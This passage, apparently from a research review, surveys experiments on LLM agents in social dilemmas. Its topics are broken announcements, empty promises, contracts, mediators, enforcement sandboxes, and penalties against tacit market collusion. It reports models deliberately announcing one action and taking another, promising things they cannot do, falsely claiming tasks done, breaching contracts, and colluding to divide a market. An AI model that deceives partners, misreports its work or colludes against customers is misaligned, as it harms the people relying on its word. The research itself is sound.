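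In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill, so the diner gains 3.8 whatever the others order. If everyone orders it, each earns 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with five players, so a diner who announces "I will order the cheap dish" should persuade nobody if they play only once.

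Announcements may matter more if the agents meet again, because each can then check whether the others did what they said. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) lists three ways talking helps people cooperate: it lets them agree on a cooperative equilibrium, makes them feel bound by their promises, and lets them renegotiate if cooperation breaks down. Feeling bound by a promise depends on human psychology, so this effect may not carry over to language models.

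### Three models in six games

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick over ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent wrote a private plan for what it would do, what it would say and how it would react to the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their actions. Afterwards they saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which they saw again when planning the next round. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise their own outcome.

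The other four games were:

- **El Farol Bar:** going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the agents go and −5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** each agent catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** a volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does.
- **Public Goods:** each agent puts up to 5 tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.

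The table shows how often agents acted differently from what they had announced when all five ran on the same model. Each figure is based on 1,000 decisions. The number in brackets is the share of these deviations that Shi and colleagues count as planned, meaning the announcement already differed from the action in the agent's private plan.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
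| **Diner's Dilemma** | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| **El Farol Bar** | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| **Public Goods** | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| **Weakest Link** | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude kept all its announcements in Weakest Link, where each agent earned the maximum of 5, but broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the four cases with the most deviation, more than 90% of it was planned. Over all 18 combinations the share was about 79%. (The paper's introduction also puts GPT-5.2 above 96% in El Farol, but the detailed results give about 32%.)

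Agents sometimes broke their announcements without acting selfishly. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. Llama agents did the opposite and earned almost 3 each. In El Farol, Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home, leaving the bar empty when two of them could have earned 10 each.

Claude became more honest in the Diner's Dilemma without becoming more cooperative. It broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. Its agents kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2, but they had mostly stopped saying they would order the cheap one. In Public Goods, both GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements at first and fewer than one in ten by the end. By then, Claude agents were contributing about two tokens each, while GPT-5.2 agents were contributing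 almost nothing, as they had announced they would.

### When different models play together

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent among four that ran on a different model. The table shows what each earned per round in the Diner's Dilemma.

| Single agent, other four | Single agent announces first | Other four | Single agent announces last | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, GPT-5.2** | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
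| **Llama, Claude** | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| **GPT-5.2, Llama** | 4.15 | 2.60 | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| **Claude, Llama** | 5.99 | 1.95 | 5.54 | 1.98 |
| **Claude, GPT-5.2** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps between Llama and the other models appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats other agents' announcements as binding and orders the cheap dish when they say they will order it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. This would explain why announcing last, after hearing everyone else, left Llama worse off.

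The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so we can work out from the payoffs how often each model ordered each dish. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, the single Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds when it announced first and 58% when it announced last. Among other Llama agents, it ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though they all announced the expensive one. Llama may therefore tend to order the cheap dish anyway, which would produce a gap even if nobody announced anything. The experiment had no version without announcements to test this.

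The gap also reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53, so GPT-5.2 must have ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time. This is hard to explain if GPT-5.2 treats announcements as cheap talk.

A payoff gap doesn't always mean that one model is exploiting another. The largest gap was in El Farol, where a single Claude agent earned 8.55 a round and the four Llama agents about 0.04. The Llama agents were staying home anyway, so Claude's visits to the bar didn't lower their payoffs.

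### Whether talking makes agents steadier

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, compared agents that could send each other messages with agents that could not. They used four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one in which the players' interests agree. Each game had six versions that described it differently, for example as a business or a social situation, and 100 pairs played each version with and without messages. When messages were allowed, both agents wrote one sentence before each round and saw each other's sentence before acting.

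Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play clearly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five, all five of which used a social or team description.

Two models account for most of the average effect. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 switched in more than 90% of cases, usually alternating between the two actions. Messages reduced their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that the alternation may come from a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer rather than from strategy.

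The content of the messages explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with different text, its partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points compared with no message. An unrelated text about the colour of the sky reduced switching by 7 points, but the same text increased switching by 8 points when it appeared to come from the partner. For Granite, the partner's latest message made almost no difference.

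These results don't conflict with those in *When Agents Lie*, because Lorè and colleagues did not measure whether actions matched messages. A GPT-5.2 agent that announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one in every round is perfectly steady, even though it breaks every announcement.

The studies seem to disagree about whether agents that talk will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised the share of rounds in which both small models cooperated from 42% to 72%. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents in single-model groups almost always defected despite talking. But the small models already cooperated fairly often without messages, and the studies also differ in group size, payoffs and instructions. Testing the larger models with and without announcements would show whether talking helps them cooperate too.

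Announcements can help a group even when some are false. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for resources and could declare future attacks. Some made false declarations even without permission to lie. Declarations still reduced the risk of extinction, although they did not stop the fighting.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

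A chatbot that promises to remind a user of something tomorrow may be unable to, because it won't run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment. Anyone who knows what tools the chatbot has and when it runs can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the chatbot makes it.

Tang and colleagues tested whether language models promise things they cannot do, using 293 requests such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time." The four open-weight models tested had 8 to 14 billion parameters, no tools, and no information about when they would run. In 45.9% of responses, they either promised something they could not do or claimed to have done it already. The program that classified the responses flagged too many as failures, but the rate is still at least 31.5% after a conservative correction. The newer and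 stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses, though the same model also judged the answers.

Giving the open-weight models a scheduling tool reduced their failure rate to 14.8%, but the models sometimes promised a reminder without using the tool. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with giving the model no extra help.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrongly refused requests, with scheduler |
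|---|---|---|---|
| **Tell the model when it runs and what it can do** | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| **Instruct it to use the tool or say no** | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| **Check each reply and rewrite failures** | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

These agents were talking to users, not playing against one another, but the same check could help an agent decide whether to rely on another's promise. If it can see the other agent's tools, it can disregard a promise that the other agent lacks the tools to keep, without judging whether that agent is honest.

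### Who may release an agent from a promise

An agent may be able to keep a promise but misjudge whether it still has to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a team's chat channel that promises one member, Alice, to book a room once the agenda is final. Someone later says not to bother. Under the paper's rule, only Alice, someone she names, or someone the operator's policy authorises can cancel the promise. A manager cannot cancel it by rank alone.

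Six models made two opposite errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, still carried out the promise in 69% of cases where Alice herself cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway when someone announced that the agenda was final. Larger models rarely made this error but gave up the promise too easily. When a colleague with no authority directly cancelled the promise, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

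The errors have different causes, since different information corrects them. A paragraph stating who may cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but Qwen3.5-9B still carried out most of the promises that Alice or her delegate had cancelled. When Wei and colleagues gave it a ledger for recording its promises and any cancellations, this error fell from 67% to 6%.

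Without the paragraph on authority, however, all the models given a ledger often recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel. The ledger and the paragraph together gave the best results, but they were clearly better than the paragraph alone for only one model, GPT-6 Luna, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 83%.

An agent's promise to Alice, like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, gives little assurance if the wrong person can cancel it, even if the agent is honest and able to keep the promise.

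### What a private plan shows about intention

Inability, misunderstanding and deceit look the same to anyone who sees only the announcement and the action. A list of the agent's tools can reveal inability. If the agent stops breaking promises once it knows who may cancel them and which are still in force, misunderstanding was probably the cause. We need to know what the agent intended when it spoke to identify deceit.

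The private plans in *When Agents Lie* help show whether an agent changed its mind after its announcement, because the agents wrote them before hearing the others' announcements in that round. An agent that plans to go to the bar, says so, and stays home after hearing three others announce that they will go may have changed its mind. An agent that plans to stay home, announces that it will go, and then stays home had chosen its action before it spoke.

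The plans don't always match the actions, though. In El Farol, Claude announced something different from its planned action in 49% of cases, but then followed the announcement in almost half of these. The agent may have planned to lie and then changed its mind, or it may have revised its plan after hearing earlier announcements and announced the new plan honestly.

The design of the experiment may also have encouraged planned deviation. The instructions asked separately what each agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the answers might differ. The researchers showed each agent its plan again before it made its announcement and before it acted, so the plan may have influenced the action as well as predicted it. Hiding the plan from some agents after they wrote it would test whether it influenced what they did.

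*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of games played only once, found that nine models deviated from announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models did so without expressing awareness that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers assigned these announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own promises.

A written plan may also misrepresent how a model reached its decision, and Shi and colleagues describe their measure as self-reported. Even an accurate plan may not reveal a motive. Llama planned nearly all its deviations in the Diner's Dilemma, but it is unclear what the model could gain by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

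Looking inside the network might provide better evidence. When Lorè and colleagues removed a component of Qwen's internal activity that distinguishes cooperative messages from self-serving ones, Qwen's rate of switching in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 6% to 70%. However, they did not check whether removing a random component would have had a similar effect.

The other agents in these games never saw the private plans. An operator could disclose its agent's plans to make the agent's announcements more believable. But an agent that expected this could write a misleading plan as easily as a misleading announcement, which would make the plan cheap talk too.

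## Binding contracts and public mediators

Two agents that don't trust each other's announcements can bring in a third party. Under a contract, the third party moves money between them based on what they do. A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it. Either device can produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents have to read the contract or the mediator's plan and trust whoever carries it out, but they don't have to read each other's code.

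### A contract that makes a lone defector pay

In the first Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5.

| A's payoff | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperation is now a dominant strategy for both A and B, meaning that each does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other's choice. Both cooperate, each gets 2, and neither makes a payment. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player in the original game gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

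The requirement that both players sign matters. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player commits to its own payments unilaterally. Suppose the lone defector's payoff is raised to 4, and each player promises to pay the other 2.5 if it defects alone. If both promises stand, both players cooperate and get 2. But A can replace its promise with an offer to pay B 1.1 if A defects and B cooperates. If A defects, B now gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B still cooperates. A therefore defects and keeps 2.9 instead of 2. A contract that takes effect only when both players accept it prevents this, because B would refuse the new terms.

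### A mediator with a published plan

A mediator doesn't need power over anyone's money, and each player can still choose to act for itself. For example, a mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, but if only one delegates, defect on that player's behalf.

| A's payoff | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
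| **A cooperates itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. The same holds for B, so both players delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, because the mediator defects for a lone delegator and A never does worse by delegating than by acting for itself. But if B defects without delegating, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so both players defecting without delegating is also an equilibrium.

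The players must know the mediator's plan before they choose. Suppose A knows that the mediator cooperates when both players delegate, but not what it does when only one does. If B delegates and A defects, A gets 1 if the mediator defects for B and 3 if it cooperates. If A believes the mediator will defect with probability *r*, it expects 3 − 2*r* from defecting, which is more than the 2 it would get from delegating whenever *r* is below 1/2. In that case A defects, the mediator defects for B as planned, and both players get 1, though both would have got 2 if A had known the plan.

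Tennenholtz's program applies much the same rule by comparing texts. With a mediator, the players have only one text to agree on, so a stray blank space can't stop two cooperative players from cooperating.

### Six language models under four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma described above, and another was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each player gains by naming a price slightly below the other's. The other two were a trust game, in which an investor depends on a partner to share the returns, and a three-player public goods game. The researchers told every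 model to maximise its own points.

The mechanisms differed in what an agent could see. Under repetition, an agent kept the same partner and saw the actions from the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, an agent got a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a mediator's plan or a contract. The agents then voted, and each read the winning proposal before deciding whether to use it.

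In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. The table gives each model's average payoff against all the models, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| | None | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Reputation, fuller record | Mediation | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
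| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning** | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning** | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| **GPT-4o** | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

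Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

Contracts and mediation gave the best results. Scores above 1 are possible under contracts because payments move points between agents. Both versions of Gemini earned more than full cooperation would have given them, while Claude, which the researchers found overly nice at times, earned about half as much. A contract can therefore produce cooperation and still divide the gains very unevenly.

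Average cooperation under repetition fell from 0.59 to 0.32 when partners changed and models saw a limited record, and to 0.23 when they saw a fuller one. The gap between the two reputation versions is within the margin of error, so the extra information may not have done any harm. Still, the models used the records poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which removes the reward for building a good reputation.

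When replicator dynamics shifted the population towards higher-earning models, the average rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts. Mediation caught up with contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate, lost their share of the population. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant strategy but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

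The models didn't always propose good rules. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, and under a smaller share in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, though, because the agents could read all the proposals and vote for the good one.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The games in CoopEval are so small that a contract can cover every outcome. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied agreements that take longer to carry out. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. An agent that reaches the goal earns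 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left.

Without a contract, an agent could promise to pay for one of the other agent's moves and then not pay. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, left 32% of these promises unfulfilled on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. In some cases, the agent may have failed to pay because it had run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of contract. A coded contract listed the squares each agent would pay for, and the game made the payments automatically. A natural-language contract covered the same kind of promise, but a judge model reread the negotiation each turn and decided whether the agreement applied. In a points contract, the agents promised each other part of their final scores.

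Coded contracts raised the two agents' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and only 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares needed, so the agents usually had to trade as well. They proposed 3.0 further trades a game under coded contracts and 1.4 under natural-language ones. When they declined a trade under a natural-language contract, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under a coded one. Perhaps the looser wording made it easier for agents to overestimate what the contract covered.

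Without contracts, no model ever found an outcome that beat what both agents could get alone on the 40 asymmetric boards, where one agent could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Suppose the weaker agent needs one chip from the stronger agent. If the stronger agent keeps the chip, it can earn 70 points and the weaker one gets nothing. If it gives the chip away, it loses 5 points, but the weaker agent can finish with 75. If the weaker agent promised 10 of those points in return, the stronger agent would end with 75 and the weaker with 65, so both would gain.

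Coded contracts raised the weaker agent's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. In 49% of cases the two agents agreed to pay for the same number of squares, even though only one of them needed help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger agent failed to look for new routes that the contract would make possible. Points contracts were often very unequal, and the stronger agent did best in them with take-it-or-leave-it offers. Five of the six models played each board only once per contract type, and none played against a different model.

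### Commitments that stop a bank run

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested commitments in larger groups. In the bank run scenario, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank survives if enough of them keep their money in, but withdrawals can force it to sell assets at a discount, so a depositor that expects others to withdraw has reason to do so first. In debt rollover, eight creditors whose loans fall due at different times choose whether to demand repayment or renew. In crowdfunding, a project needs pledges from fourteen of fifteen investors, and each has reason to keep its money elsewhere until the others have pledged.

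In the basic version, the agents could not communicate and saw only their own position and the overall financial figures from the previous round. The researchers then added three ways to commit, all enforced by the simulation:

- **Paid commitments:** the bank, borrower or founder pays participants that promise to stay. They can't withdraw from the deal, and the payer chooses which deals to disclose.
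- **Unpaid agreements:** the bank, borrower or founder asks for commitments without paying. Signers see the total committed and can leave with one round's notice.
- **Coalitions:** participants organise themselves. Members see one another's positions, vote on whether to show outsiders the total, and can't rejoin once they leave.

The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower paid its debts or the project launched. Each figure covers 35 runs, five for each of seven models.

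| | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank run** | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| **Debt rollover** | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| **Crowdfunding** | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Early commitments seemed to matter most. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. A visible total gave the others a reason to stay. One uncommitted depositor cited the certified total and put its own chance of withdrawing at 5%. But groups that were already less prone to panic may also have been more willing to commit, so the comparison doesn't show how much the early commitments helped.

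Payment was less effective than one might expect, partly because the bank's promised payments added to its debts. Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than compensation. Their design can't establish this, because the three mechanisms also differ in who organises them, what participants see and how they can leave. The study also had no version in which agents could talk without binding themselves, so talking alone may account for some of the improvement.

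Coalitions saved all five banks when the agents ran on Claude Sonnet and none when they ran on GPT Terra. Crowdfunding projects among Claude agents launched only when the founder paid for commitments.

### Training agents to commit

Zhu and colleagues trained agents to make commitments through reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its long-run reward. In each round of their Markov commitment game, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. If anyone declines, all the agents choose their actions freely.

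In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can therefore make its commitment to cooperate depend on the other agent proposing cooperation too, much as it could with a conditional rule. But each agent discloses only one proposed action, so they avoid the problem of rules that refer to each other without end.

The training method, differentiable commitment learning, repeats these steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies, and each learns to estimate its long-run reward, *Q*, from the current situation and everyone's actions.
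2. Each agent improves its free choice of action, using only the rounds in which the plan failed.
3. It becomes more likely to commit to plans that it expects to be better than free play, and less likely to commit to worse ones.
4. It adjusts its proposals, taking into account how a different proposal would change the other agents' willingness to commit.

Step 4 uses the others' commitment policies or, in a decentralised version, the agent's own estimates of them. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would make anyone worse off than free play. For each agent *j*, it adds min(0, *Q<sub>j</sub>*(plan) − *Q<sub>j</sub>*(free play)) to the quantity maximised in training. A plan for mutual cooperation gives each player 2 instead of 1, so the penalty adds nothing. A plan in which A defects and B cooperates gives B 0 instead of 1, so the penalty adds −1.

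Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to reject plans in which only the other side defected. In another game, one agent can gain 2 only by making the other lose 1. No single-round plan benefits both, but when the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, so each had a net gain of 1 every two rounds.

A rival method, in which agents learned to agree on contracts with payments, ended in mutual defection. A contract could have prevented this. The study's payoffs are the ones used above with 3 subtracted from each, so a payment of 1.5 would have made cooperation dominant, but the learners didn't find a contract that both would accept.

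### Who enforces the agreement

The experiments described so far had enforcers that never failed, but Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed the enforcer in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Their agents negotiated a catering contract, then carried it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoiled stock and lost deliveries. With partners that kept their side of the deal, language models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when it was easy to keep. Direct instructions or institutional incentives to comply lowered this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less.

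Courts usually enforce contracts for people and companies. A wronged party can take legal action after a breach (*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, 2023). *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Even if it did, a legal duty alone would not give the agent a reason to care. Courts therefore have to act through the operator, and compensation can't undo every kind of harm.

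An online platform can act sooner, for example by holding a payment in escrow until the work is done. Escrow is one of the devices that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting to agents. A platform can also keep a public record of how agents behave, which gives them a reputation to lose. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) compares reputation to collateral, but it is weak collateral if an agent can open a new account under another name. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) considers identity checks an impractical safeguard against collusion, because false identities of this kind are a bigger problem with software agents than with people. The platform may also favour one side.

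A smart contract is code that runs automatically when certain conditions hold. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Smart contracts remove the need for a court or platform, but they control only what happens on the blockchain. For example, a smart contract can release a payment but can't make anyone deliver a parcel.

Smart contracts can also favour whoever commits first. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making it the Stackelberg leader. The contract can also fix a response to each of the follower's possible actions. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes vendors competing to sell a popsicle worth 1 to a buyer. The first vendor commits to a price of 0 if any rival commits to a price other than 1, so no rival can win the sale by undercutting. Otherwise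 it charges 1, or 0 if the buyer commits to buy from it and make a side payment of 1. The buyer pays 1 either way, despite the competition. Such contracts give agents a strong reason to enter the commitment races described earlier.

Cryptography can stop others from responding to a commitment too early. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a commitment scheme that works like a sealed envelope. The sender sends a coded message that fixes its choice without revealing it, and later supplies a key that proves what the choice was. Two agents could use this to submit random numbers for a lottery without either seeing the other's number first. The sender can still refuse to supply the key, so the rules have to treat refusal as a loss. Sealing wouldn't help the popsicle buyer unless the first vendor had to seal its contract too.

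Secure hardware addresses the problem that an agent may disclose one program and run another. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a computer, can give outsiders proof that the expected program is running, even though they can't inspect the machine. This is called remote attestation. Outsiders have to trust the hardware, and they learn only which program is running. If that program is a large language model, they still don't know what it will do.

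Ciliberto and colleagues try to avoid this problem by checking the agent's actions instead of the agent. Their system, the Airlock, runs the agent in an isolated environment and controls all the agent's tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. Both parties use remote attestation to check the Airlock's software before they sign the contract.

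In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that sets a budget of €2,000, requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7, and allows the family's passport to go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, which rules it out. Once the trip is booked and the visa is granted, the agent proves that the work is complete and the Airlock releases a €300 fee without asking the family.

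The family doesn't need to know the agent's goals or how it reasons. But both sides have to trust the Airlock's software, its proof checker and its descriptions of what each tool does, and they have to write a contract that matches their intentions. Under the contract, they accept a separate model's hotel ratings as true, so a hotel could still get an 8 because of flattering photographs.

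## Published rules in a market of AI sellers

Contracts and mediators serve the agents that use them, but a regulator's rules are meant to protect customers, and sellers may earn more by evading those rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether public rules with automatic penalties could stop language-model sellers from dividing a market between themselves.

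### How two sellers divide a market

Two firms, each run by a language model, sell goods A and B. In every round each firm decides how much of each good to make, up to 100 units in total. The models can't send messages, but they see recent prices, outputs and profits, and keep notes from round to round. Their prompts contain an instruction to maximise long-run profit and no suggestion to cooperate.

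The design follows an earlier experiment in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which a good's price was 100 minus half its total output. Suppose one firm makes A for $40 and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The table compares three outcomes.

| | Output of each firm's cheaper good | Output of its dearer good | Price of each good | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
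| **Nash equilibrium of one round** | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| **Complete market division** | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |
| **80 units and 5 units** | 80 | 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 |

Sellers collude when they hold back from competing to earn more together, as the output-restricting programs did earlier. Collusion is tacit if they have no agreement. Under complete division, either firm could gain $200 in one round by making 20 units of the other's good, so it holds back only if it expects the other to respond later.

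Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far the firms exceed the Nash equilibrium on two measures. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two goods. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a good, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 if one firm makes everything. A run is severe if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above its equilibrium level or concentration is more than 80% above. Complete division of the market exceeds both limits, at 267% and 86%.

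The tiers measure market division, though, not the price customers pay. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That split would also count as severe, yet the price is lower than in the Nash equilibrium and the firms earn slightly less. A drop to a lower tier therefore does not prove that customers are better off.

### From evidence to sanction

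In one regime, the firms faced no rules. In another, each prompt contained a notice that prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. The notice warned that conduct might be monitored, but nobody enforced it. The last regime had a public, machine-readable rulebook, which the researchers call a governance graph. It lists the statuses a firm can have, such as warned or fined, the permitted changes between them, and the evidence and penalties for each change.

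A violation goes through these steps:

1. A detector calculates concentration and specialisation from the firms' public outputs. It also looks for outputs that change together or stay unusually close. It uses fixed formulas, not a language model.
2. If the firms keep specialising, the detector opens a case that names the rule and the evidence.
3. A program selects the next move in the rulebook, which for a firm in good standing is a warning. A separate controller checks that the rulebook allows this move and records it in a log that nobody can edit.
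4. The firm's next prompt says that it is under review, until which round, and that penalties will follow if the pattern continues. It also shows the other firm's standing.
5. If the pattern continues, the firm loses 35% of its profit for the round, or at least $200. The rate can rise to 75% and then 100%, and persistent coordination can lead to suspension from the market.
6. Two rounds of recovery earn the firm a credit, which it can use to lower its penalty. A firm can also regain good standing when the evidence clears.

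In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm read in round 25 that its penalty rate was 100%, that it had paid $3,028.20 so far, and that its rival was in good standing.

In the example above, division earns a firm about $356 more per round than the Nash equilibrium, and a 35% fine on $1,800 is $630. Dividing the market becomes unprofitable once the firm expects a fine in more than about 56% of the rounds when it divides. At the 100% rate, the figure is about 20%. But the firms couldn't have made this calculation in advance, because the notices summarise the rulebook and leave out the detection thresholds and the schedule of fines.

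### What the rules changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times, with 15 runs for each of six pairs of models.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Mean tier, all runs** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Two Grok-4 Fast firms** | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| **Two GPT-5 Mini firms** | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
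| **Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms** | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| **GPT-5 Mini and Gemini** | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| **Gemini and Grok** | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| **Grok and GPT-5 Mini** | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

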